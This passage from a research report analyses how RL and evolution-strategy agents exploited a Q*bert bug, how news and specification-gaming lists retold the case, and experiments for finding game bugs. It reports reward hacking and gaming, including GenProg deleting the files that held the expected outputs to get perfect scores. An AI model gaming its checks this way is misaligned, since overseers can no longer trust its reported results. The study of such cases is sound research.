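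Random moves affect both finding the trigger and staying in the blinking state. Suppose a network would normally jump as soon as a round ends, but the trigger requires a pause of half a second, or eight decisions. With a 1% chance of a random move at each decision and 18 possible inputs, the chance that single random moves produce eight idle steps in a row is about 1 in 10²⁶.

But the behavior of RL agents can change in other ways. Their weights shift throughout training, so a network that jumps immediately may pause first after a few thousand more updates. Some RL agents also have random noise in their weights, as evolved networks do. Rainbow, for example, adds it through a component called Noisy Networks.

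Once the platforms blink, a random jump off the edge can lose the player a life. If 1% of moves are random, 25,000 decisions include about 250 random moves, enough to end many games early. A network that usually survives them could still score hundreds of thousands of points.

Sticky actions, which Machado and colleagues recommended, disrupt the timing of inputs, so they would make the bug rarer but wouldn't rule it out. If a trigger needed 20 inputs to arrive exactly on time, and each had a 25% chance of delay, all 20 would be on time in only 0.3% of attempts (0.75²⁰). The Q*bert trigger probably doesn't need such exact timing, because Glen Sampson reproduced it by hand, and a person's timing varies by more than a frame or two.

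### Six evolution runs are too few

The Freiburg comparison provides little evidence about which algorithm is better at finding the bug. If both were equally likely to find it, a single success among six runs would still come from the canonical algorithm half the time.

| Algorithm | Runs with the exploit | 95% confidence interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical ES | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
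| OpenAI's ES | 0 of 3 | 0% to 71% |

Chrabaszcz and colleagues also plot results for six different numbers of parents, with three runs each, for a total of 18 canonical ES runs on Q*bert, including the three in the main comparison. They describe the bug in only one network and don't say how many others found it. They published their code, so others can repeat the runs with a detector for the blinking state. But the results would be weak evidence about RL, because neither of the two algorithms they tested is a standard RL method.

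### A reinforcement learner with 572,510 points

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN-1. Unlike DQN, it estimates 200 points across the range of possible future rewards for each action, then picks the action with the highest average. It differs from the paper's other version, QR-DQN-0, only in the formula for the training error.

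The agent trained for 200 million frames. After every million, Dabney and colleagues paused training, tested the network for 500,000 frames, and recorded its average score. They published the highest average. This procedure is good at revealing a rare exploit because the exploit can raise the published score even if only one checkpoint uses it.

| Agent | Q*bert score |
|---|---|
| DQN | 13,117 |
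| C51 | 23,784 |
| QR-DQN-0 | 26,646 |
| QR-DQN-1 | 572,510 |

Dabney and colleagues do not comment on the jump. Other numbers in the paper suggest that 572,510 is not a misprint for 57,251.0. QR-DQN-1's mean score over 57 games is 915% of the human level, 34 percentage points above QR-DQN-0's. Recalculating that gap from the individual scores gives 33 to 38 points with 572,510, depending on the human baseline for Video Pinball. With 57,251, QR-DQN-1 would be at least 30 points behind QR-DQN-0.

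The average score also limits how long the games can have lasted. Four games whose scores are multiples of 25 could average 572,506.25 or 572,512.50, but nothing in between, and one, two or three games can't produce the published figure either. The 500,000-frame test must therefore have contained at least five games, averaging at most 100,000 frames each, or just under 28 minutes. The average could be slightly longer if the last game ran past the end of the test.

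Ordinary play could not plausibly earn that much in 28 minutes. At 3,625 points per round, the agent would have to finish 158 pyramids, one every 10.6 seconds. The bonus probably takes about five of those seconds, which leaves about five to change all 21 cubes while avoiding Coily. If the agent instead earned the points by luring Coily to his death, at 500 points each time, it would have to do so every 1.5 seconds. Earning points both ways would slow the required pace somewhat, but not enough to make it plausible.

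The blinking platforms could easily explain the score. The agent needed to average 343 points a second, 58% of the rate in the Freiburg games. It could have spent a little over half its playing time in the blinking state, or used the bug in some games and failed in others. A different, unknown exploit is possible, but it would have to produce points almost as quickly as this one. A recording or individual game scores could confirm the explanation.

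If QR-DQN-1 used the bug, it did so despite having most of the supposed disadvantages of RL. Dabney and colleagues followed DQN's training procedure, which presumably included clipped rewards, discounting and episodes that ended when the agent lost a life. They also kept a 1% chance of a random move during training.

Lehman and colleagues give the previous best score as around 24,000, which matches C51's. But QR-DQN-1's average score was already public, and it was more than twice the Freiburg network's 263,242.

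Related agents did not repeat the score of 572,510. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports 25,750 from a single run of IQN, QR-DQN's direct successor. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning via Moment Matching* (2020) reports an average of 28,448 over three runs of MMDQN. One run at 572,510 would have lifted that average above 190,000, so none of the three can have come close. If C51 and both versions of QR-DQN had one run each, this family of algorithms reached a suspicious score in one of seven runs, which is compatible with the canonical ES's one in three.

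### Other high scores

HyperAI's public list of results, *Atari Games On Atari 2600 Qbert*, contains several more scores that ordinary play may not explain. The highest comes from *Agent57* (2020), which describes an agent designed to beat the human baseline in all 57 games. Toromanoff and colleagues say that most recent work stopped test games after 30 minutes. The table shows how fast each agent would have to finish rounds to reach its score in 30 minutes if all its points came from cubes and bonuses.

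| Agent | Q*bert score | Seconds per round |
|---|---|---|
| Agent57 | 580,328 | 11 |
| R2D2 | 408,850 | 16 |
| IMPALA | 351,200 | 19 |
| Ape-X | 302,391 | 22 |
| A2C with self-imitation | 104,976 | 62 |
| DreamerV2 | 94,688 | 69 |
| MuZero | 72,276 | 90 |

If Agent57's games had the usual time limit, its score is about as suspicious as QR-DQN-1's. The scores of R2D2, IMPALA and Ape-X are harder to judge. The bonus takes about five seconds, which would leave Ape-X 16 seconds to clear a pyramid, and a program with perfect reactions might manage that. The last three scores are well within reach of a good ordinary player. A longer time limit would make every score less suspicious. Toromanoff and colleagues list a human record of 2,400,000, and such records take several hours.

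In *Observe and Look Further*, Ape-X averaged 380,152 points over 200 episodes that began from positions in human games, so it had not simply memorized one sequence of moves from the start of the game. It either played very well or had learned to trigger the bug from many positions, which the Freiburg network could not do.

The spread of the scores can provide a clue as well. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports results for an agent called MEME at two stages of training:

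| Training frames | Q*bert score |
|---|---|
| 200 million | 96,190 ± 17,377 |
| 1 billion | 238,454 ± 272,387 |

At the later stage the spread is larger than the average, as it was for the Freiburg network. Scores can't be far below zero, so one or a few very high results must be pulling the average up. For example, one run at about 848,000 and five at about 117,000 would produce these numbers. This could happen if the agent found a bug, or learned a skill, in only some runs. The same paper reports that Agent57 averaged 437,607 ± 111,088 after 90 billion frames, up from only 3,807 after one billion.

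A low score doesn't prove that an agent missed the bug. The usual 30-minute limit allows 108,000 frames, compared with 100,000 in Freiburg. An agent that used the exploit for the whole game at the Freiburg rate would earn about 1,059,000 points. If the counter rolls over at a million without correction, ALE would report only about 59,000, so a network that exploited the bug perfectly could rank below MuZero in the table. MuZero's score probably came simply from good ordinary play, but confirming that would require a recording.

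Recent results are even less informative. None of the agents named above from HyperAI's list is newer than 2021. Wizwand's *Deep Reinforcement Learning on Q*bert Atari 2600* lists four methods from April 2026 with scores between 7,595 and 8,160, roughly what an agent earns by finishing two rounds. These methods differ in how they reuse past experience and are not the strongest agents of their time. Their scores are interquartile means, which leave out the lowest and highest quarters of results, so if one run in six found the bug, the average would exclude its score.

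### An experiment that would decide

The published scores come from different training lengths, time limits and ways of averaging, so they can't show which algorithms find the bug most often. A useful comparison could follow *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022), which planted artificial bugs in two games and counted how many of 1,000 episodes reached them. In CartPole, a game about balancing a pole, an ordinary RL agent found at least one of two bugs in a median of 706 episodes, and the paper's own method, RELINE, did so in 984. A random player rarely found any, partly because it lost too quickly.

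A similar test for Q*bert could compare the canonical ES, OpenAI's ES, a genetic algorithm, QR-DQN-1 and a policy gradient method such as PPO. All would use the same ROM, ALE version, set of inputs and time limit. They should also play the same total number of frames, since QR-DQN-1 had only 200 million, while a Freiburg run may have used billions.

The experiment needs a detector for the bug, because total scores can give both false positives and false negatives. The simplest detector would flag any 15 seconds in which the agent earns more than 6,000 points. The blinking platforms yield about 8,800 in that time, while a normal round yields 3,625 plus a few extras. The program would store a save state at each alarm so that a person could check the screen. The RAM byte that may hold the bonus timer could serve as a second detector once someone confirms its function.

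The detector should run during training as well as in the final tests. This would separate two abilities that a final score mixes together:

- Reaching the state: how many frames each algorithm plays before the first alarm, and how many runs never have one.
- Keeping the exploit: how often a run that has triggered the bug by accident learns to do it regularly.

The second ability is also easy to test on its own. Researchers could start every algorithm from a save state a few seconds before the trigger and check whether each one learns to enter the blinking state and stay there. If all of them do, the view that any optimizer will learn to exploit the bug is right, and the algorithms differ only in how easily they reach it.

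To find out which settings matter, the team could use one RL algorithm and change one setting at a time. It would turn off clipping in one group of runs, let episodes continue after a lost life in another, raise the discount factor in a third and add sticky actions in a fourth. The calculations above suggest that clipping will matter least.

Comparing how often algorithms find the bug would take a lot of computation, mainly because it requires many runs. If one algorithm finds the bug in a third of its runs and another in 5%, detecting the difference reliably (80% power at the usual 5% significance level) takes about 30 runs of each. If the second algorithm's rate is 15%, it takes more than 80. A Freiburg run used 4,000 processor-hours, so 30 runs would need 120,000. Toromanoff and colleagues estimate that training an RL agent on one game takes about a week on one graphics processor, so 30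 runs would take a little over half a year on a single machine.

Repeated runs of the same RL algorithm may also resemble each other. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), a study of automated testing for the ice hockey game NHL 26, ran a standard RL algorithm many times. The runs kept finding the same two ways to score, nine times with one type of shot and eleven with another, all from similar positions. Two runs of a method that rewards new solutions found both of these and eight more. A Q*bert comparison should therefore include an RL agent with a similar reward. If that agent finds the blinking platforms much more often than ordinary RL does, the variety of the search matters more than whether the algorithm is evolutionary.

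## How the cases were retold, and the deliberate search for game bugs, 2018 to 2026

The Freiburg preprint appeared on 24 February 2018, and within a week news sites were presenting the blinking platforms as the work of a program that cheats. Most described the exploit correctly but were less careful about which version of Q*bert contains the error, how often the exploit worked and how much training the program had needed.

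The Verge probably corrected its description of the bug after publication. A blog that copied the story from the site's news feed has "a bug in the arcade classic Q*bert", while the excerpt on Slashdot has "a bug in the port of the retro video game". The arcade wording names the wrong program and contradicts Warren Davis, who says in the same story that he doubts the arcade version would do this.

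The biggest omission in the retellings was how often the agent failed. According to the preprint, 22 of the 30 test games ended with a low score, so the trick worked about one time in four. The Verge, the BBC and MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes, that's by cheating* (2018) don't mention this. Alphr's *AI learns to cheat at Q\*bert* claims that the agent learned to exploit the bug "every time it played". CIO Dive noted that the results varied between test games, and Silicon UK gave the 22-of-30 figure.

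Some news stories also made the discovery sound effortless. Business Insider's *A computer was trained to play Qbert and immediately broke the game* (2018) is wrong about "immediately", because none of the canonical ES networks showed the exploit after one hour of training. Inverse's *A.I. Uses Evolutionary Algorithm to Find Previously Unknown Video Game Hack* says the algorithm reached its score "in a matter of minutes". That is true of the game, which lasted up to 28 minutes, but training took ten hours on 400 processors.

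Other slips concern what the program did or beat:

- The BBC describes the Coily trick as tempting Q*bert to commit suicide. The agent controls Q*bert, and it is Coily who takes the bait.
- MIT Technology Review says the same trick let the agent "progress through the game", although an agent using it stops working on the pyramid.
- CIO Dive says the team beat reinforcement learning algorithms from a 2017 study. That study is evidently the one by Salimans and his colleagues, who used an evolution strategy, not RL.
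- Alphr says the program smashed the game's all-time record, but Toromanoff and colleagues list a human record of 2,400,000.

A later Kotaku Australia article says players have duplicated the glitch in tool-assisted speedruns, for which people prepare the inputs frame by frame, normally in an emulator. The article does not mention that a hobbyist reported reproducing the bug on a console, which is the evidence against an emulator flaw.

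Alphr's article quotes a statement that the researchers gave to The Register. They explained that the agent first learned to almost complete the first level through many small improvements. They suspected that one noisy copy then ran into the bug, received the highest weight in the average and slowly pulled the search towards networks that triggered it more often. This fits the algorithm, which gives the best copy about 8% of the weight. Their account is still a reconstruction, since they didn't say that they had found that copy.

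The researchers also told The Register that the bug might appear only after moves that seem wasteful, which would make it extremely hard to discover with standard RL. Geeks Are Sexy made much the same argument for evolutionary methods, but the researchers had offered it only as a possibility and said they did not know the precise conditions for the bug.

### From news story to standard example

The two cases then entered collections of AI mishaps, where most people now learn about them. Lehman and colleagues describe their collection, selected from 90 submissions, as fact-checked. Their account of Q*bert corrects the preprint on the Coily trick but leaves out the 22 failed games, although two of the co-authors had helped measure those failures. A reader would think that the agent could always trigger the blinking state.

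Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, began a public list in 2018 and introduced it in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. Each entry has a title, a description of a sentence or two and a link to the source. A copy of the list from April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has four entries on Q*bert and Montezuma's Revenge exploits that this report covers:

| Entry | Key wording | What the entry leaves out |
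|---|---|---|
| Q*bert, million | "the agent quickly gains a huge amount of points" | The 22 failed games and the console reproduction |
| Q*bert, cliff | "gives it enough points for an extra life" | The later account, in which the jump costs no life |
| Montezuma's Revenge, key | "exploit a flaw in the emulator to make a key re-appear" | The authors' later account |
| Montezuma's Revenge, room | "collect unlimited points" | That players already knew the trick |

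The first entry quotes the preprint but omits, without marking the cut, the sentence in which the agent completes the first level and starts jumping around. The key entry's wording matches OpenAI's code release. That entry links to the July 2018 blog post as its source, not to the December paper in which Salimans and Chen called the key's return a feature of the game.

The key entry includes a bracketed warning that this "may be an intentional feature of the game rather than a bug", with a link to a discussion on the forum Hacker News. If that discussion followed the July post, as seems likely, readers had questioned the emulator explanation before Salimans and Chen dropped it. The two may then have accepted a correction from someone who knew the game, which would make their change of mind less independent.

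Short entries suit the list's main use. A reader of Krakovna's post called concrete examples a valuable shortcut for explaining safety problems, and other posts still linked to hers in July 2026. But a single line is too short to include the evidence for where a fault lies. Anyone who quotes "a flaw in the emulator" from the list without the note repeats an explanation that its authors gave up in 2018.

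*Specification gaming*, a DeepMind blog post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), reports around 60 collected examples. Its text does not describe the blinking platforms or the key, but it contains the fullest argument for keeping both in such a list.

### A wrong objective or a broken game

Krakovna's 2018 post defines specification gaming as a solution that literally meets the stated objective but doesn't solve the problem as the designer intended. She wanted "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". The definition covers loopholes in both the scoring rule and the software.

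Krakovna and colleagues include software bugs because they consider the choice of training environment, as well as the reward, part of specifying a task. Researchers who overlook a bug in the environment have therefore specified a different task from the one they intended. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They write that the underlying problem "isn't the bug itself but a failure of abstraction". The designers of a real traffic system could just as easily assume, without noticing, that the routing software has no security holes.

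Lehman and colleagues distinguish "misspecified fitness functions", where the researcher asked for the wrong thing, from "unintended debugging", where evolution "reveals and exploits previously unknown software or hardware bugs". They put Q*bert in the debugging group and count such finds as useful, because a hidden error would otherwise remain a liability. Their definition requires a bug to be previously unknown, so the blinking platforms fit but the Coily trick doesn't, because they say it was a known bug.

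Two results by Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in the early 1990s, illustrate the distinction between a flawed measure and flawed physics. He rewarded creatures for their average speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would learn to walk. Some grew tall and rigid and fell over, which is a fast way to move. The simulated physics was correct, so Sims fixed the measure by letting each creature settle before he started measuring. In his swimming experiments, the flaw was in the physics. The simulation calculated motion in small time steps by a simple method that became inaccurate for fast movements, and some creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that the errors added up and pushed them through the water. After Sims patched exploits of this kind, evolution produced many genuine ways of moving.

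This suggests a test. Repair the software, leave the reward alone, and ask whether a high score now means what the researchers wanted.

| Behaviour | Error in the software? | After a repair, does a high score mean good play? |
|---|---|---|
| Blinking platforms in Q*bert | Almost certainly, in the cartridge | Yes, unless other bugs remain |
| Luring Coily off the pyramid | Yes, according to players and Lehman and colleagues | Yes, unless other bugs remain |
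| Endless treasure room | Probably, in the cartridge | Yes |
| Returning key | Probably not | There is nothing to repair |
| Score counter that rolls over | Yes, in ALE | Yes, but the repair changes the reward |

By this test, the two 2018 cases belong in different categories. In Q*bert, the score is a reasonable objective, but the game is faulty. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent probably used a rule that the agent's developers hadn't known about, which is ordinary good play.

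The distinction does not hold for the rollover. ALE's subtraction is a programming error, but it also defines the reward, so fixing the code also corrects the objective. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar case in GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty code. GenProg scored each evolved program by how closely its output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. One program deleted those files, after which it and the other programs received perfect scores. Lehman and colleagues list this under misspecified fitness, although a test that gives full marks when the answers are missing looks very much like a bug.

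Some entries on Krakovna's list fit her category poorly. One is the Elevator Action agent that Toromanoff and colleagues described, which stays on the first floor and repeatedly kills the same enemy for a small reward. The agent exploits no bug and would earn more by playing properly, so it sounds like one of the suboptimal solutions she wanted to exclude.

The phrase "failure of abstraction" also doesn't quite fit Q*bert. The sliding robot exploited a difference between the simulation and the physical world. If the hobbyists' reports are correct, Stella imitated the console faithfully in this case, and the researchers were wrong about the cartridge. The broader argument still holds, because they still made a false assumption about the task.

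How much it matters that an agent exploits a loophole depends on the purpose of the research. Krakovna and colleagues say that when Atari games are used to benchmark learning algorithms, it doesn't matter whether an agent uses a loophole, and finding one is even a good sign. Chrabaszcz and colleagues evidently agreed, since they list finding bugs among their paper's contributions. An anonymous Slashdot commenter said more bluntly that the program was "winning according to the rules as discovered by the AI".

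The blinking-platform bug gave one network an average of 263,242 points in Q*bert, but that network probably lost all its lives on the first pyramid in many of its test games. The average is a poor benchmark result because it mostly reflects how often the network triggered the bug and is a weak measure of how well it plays. Finding a rare bug may also be difficult, but it isn't the skill people have in mind when they compare Q*bert scores.

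### Change the reward, patch the game or add a note

Someone who sees the exploit as a flaw in the objective will want to change the reward. In Q*bert, a researcher could reward the agent only for reaching a new pyramid. Neither exploit leads to one, so neither would earn any reward. But rewards would be much rarer, which would slow learning.

A new reward can also have its own loophole. Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump and first measured how high their centre of gravity rose. Some became tall towers that never moved. He then measured how far the block that started lowest got from the ground, and evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole that fell over, swinging its foot into the air.

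People who see the bug as a software error will prefer to patch the game. A Slashdot commenter called Ksevio pointed out that this is fairly easy, since the game runs in an emulator on a PC. But a patched Q*bert is different from the game people play, and its scores can't be compared with earlier ones.

Patching one bug may not be enough, because an optimizer may find another. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it placed all the atoms at a single point. The physicists corrected their model, the algorithm produced another impossible arrangement, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Q*bert has other bugs that an optimizer might exploit. For example, if the player jumps towards an enemy just as it jumps towards him, the two pass through each other. According to the Atari Compendium, a player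 who has learned the timing finds it difficult to die, and a user called Atarian7 claimed in mckafka99's thread that he could score endlessly this way.

The remaining option is to keep the game and the reward and report the score with a note. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did this when they mentioned the 22 low-scoring games. A fuller note would give the median as well as the mean, the share of games in which the agent used the exploit, and the points earned before and after the exploit began. The median alone would have been revealing, because it must be low when 22 of the 30 scores are low.

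Researchers have also filtered out the unwanted behaviour. The Go-Explore team discarded playthroughs that might have used the treasure-room bug before training its networks, and Mhammedi and Cohan discarded attempts that lost a key at the platform. This resembles MIT Technology Review's 2018 recommendation to limit the strategies an AI may use. Such filtering works only for exploits that somebody has already noticed.

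The note seems the best choice for a benchmark. It takes almost no work, it keeps old scores comparable, and nobody has to settle whether the fault is in the game. A team that wants an agent to play Q*bert well has more reason to patch the bug, since training on the faulty game may teach the network to stop playing.

### Searching for defects on purpose

Researchers can also use optimizers to look for bugs deliberately. This idea comes partly from an accident in 1997, when Robert Feldt was evolving control software for the cable that stops an aircraft on a carrier deck. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no error in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. Enormous forces were overflowing its calculation and sometimes came out as zero.

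The same arithmetic makes an Atari score counter roll over, but here the overflow helped the optimizer. According to Lehman and colleagues, the experiment led Feldt to propose using evolution to test software, and others later recognized this as early work in search-based software engineering.

A Slashdot reader commenting on the Q*bert story asked whether the technique could test ordinary applications and look for security holes, and guessed that it would need a lot of computing time. The Freiburg team's figures support that guess. Three runs of the canonical ES on each of eight games took about 96,000 processor-hours, and the team reported bugs in only one game.

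A score is also a poor guide for a tester because it leads the search toward bugs that raise the score and away from those that lower it or leave it unchanged, such as the hang in BattleZone. A deliberate search therefore needs a reason to try unusual situations and a way to recognize a defect, both of which the Freiburg runs lacked.

Studies of game testing differ in how they identify bugs. The RELINE study planted its bugs, so its program could register every find automatically. Its counts are reliable, but planted bugs may be much easier to reach than one that Q*bert players overlooked for decades. In the NHL 26 study, someone who knows the game still has to decide which ways of scoring are defects and which are good hockey.

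Reports of accidental finds suggest ways to encourage unusual situations. Antoine Cully and others prepared a six-legged robot for damage using an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which divides the possible behaviours into a grid and looks for the best solution in every cell, including cells that seem hopeless. One cell required the robot to walk without putting a foot on the ground, which the team thought was impossible. The algorithm found a solution in which the robot turned over and walked on its elbows.

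A similar grid could map the Q*bert trigger. Each cell would stand for one combination of conditions at the end of a round: Q*bert's row (6 values), Coily's row or his absence (7), the number of decisions before the next jump (0 to 15, so 16 values) and the lives left (1 to 4). That makes

6 × 7 × 16 × 4 = 2,688 cells

A researcher would need save states from shortly before the end of many rounds. From each, the program would finish the pyramid, wait for the set number of decisions and then play for 15 seconds (900 frames). Ten attempts per cell would take about 24 million frames, roughly an eighth of what QR-DQN-1 played in training. Cells in which the agent scores far more than the normal bonus would show where the bug begins.

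The number of lives is worth testing separately, because two AtariAge users disagreed about it and the researchers suggested that the bug might require the agent to lose a life. The simplest test is to replay a recording that leads to the blinking state, pause shortly before the round ends, change only the byte that stores the number of lives, and then replay the remaining inputs. If the platforms still blink, the bug doesn't depend on finishing on the last life. The test would also bear on the researchers' suggestion, but it wouldn't show whether the earlier deaths helped by changing the timing.

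### Real consoles and rewritten games

A program connected to a real console could repeat the hobbyists' tests with a complete record of its inputs. The easiest way is to send a recorded sequence of moves to the joystick port, but the console must start in the same state as the emulator. If its initial memory or timing differs slightly, Coily takes another path and the recording becomes useless, whether or not Stella is accurate.

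A trained network can react to such differences because it sees the screen. It would need a device that captures the picture, shrinks it as ALE users do and returns a joystick move quickly enough. The Freiburg network, if its weights survive, succeeded in 8 of 30 games in the emulator. At that rate, the chance that it fails in 15 independent games is

(22/30)¹⁵ ≈ 1%

Fifteen failures on the console would look like evidence of an emulator flaw, but the capture device's delay could also cause them, because the trigger depends on timing. The researcher should first run the network in Stella through the same device. If it succeeds there and fails on the console, the delay can't explain the difference. One clear success on the console would confirm the hobbyists' result.

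The console must also be an original one with the cartridge in it. Some modern machines play Atari games through a built-in emulator, which might cause a bug.

Rewritten games can't replace this test. If the blinking platforms appear in ALE but not in a version of Q*bert programmed from scratch, as the JAXtari team did with other Atari games, the cause could be a flaw in Stella or an error in the cartridge that the new programmers didn't copy. If the key in a rewritten Montezuma's Revenge returns after a while, this shows only that the programmers knew the key did this and chose to include it.

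They let researchers change the rules. For example, researchers can train agents on a version of Montezuma's Revenge in which the first key never returns, to measure how much agents gain when it does.
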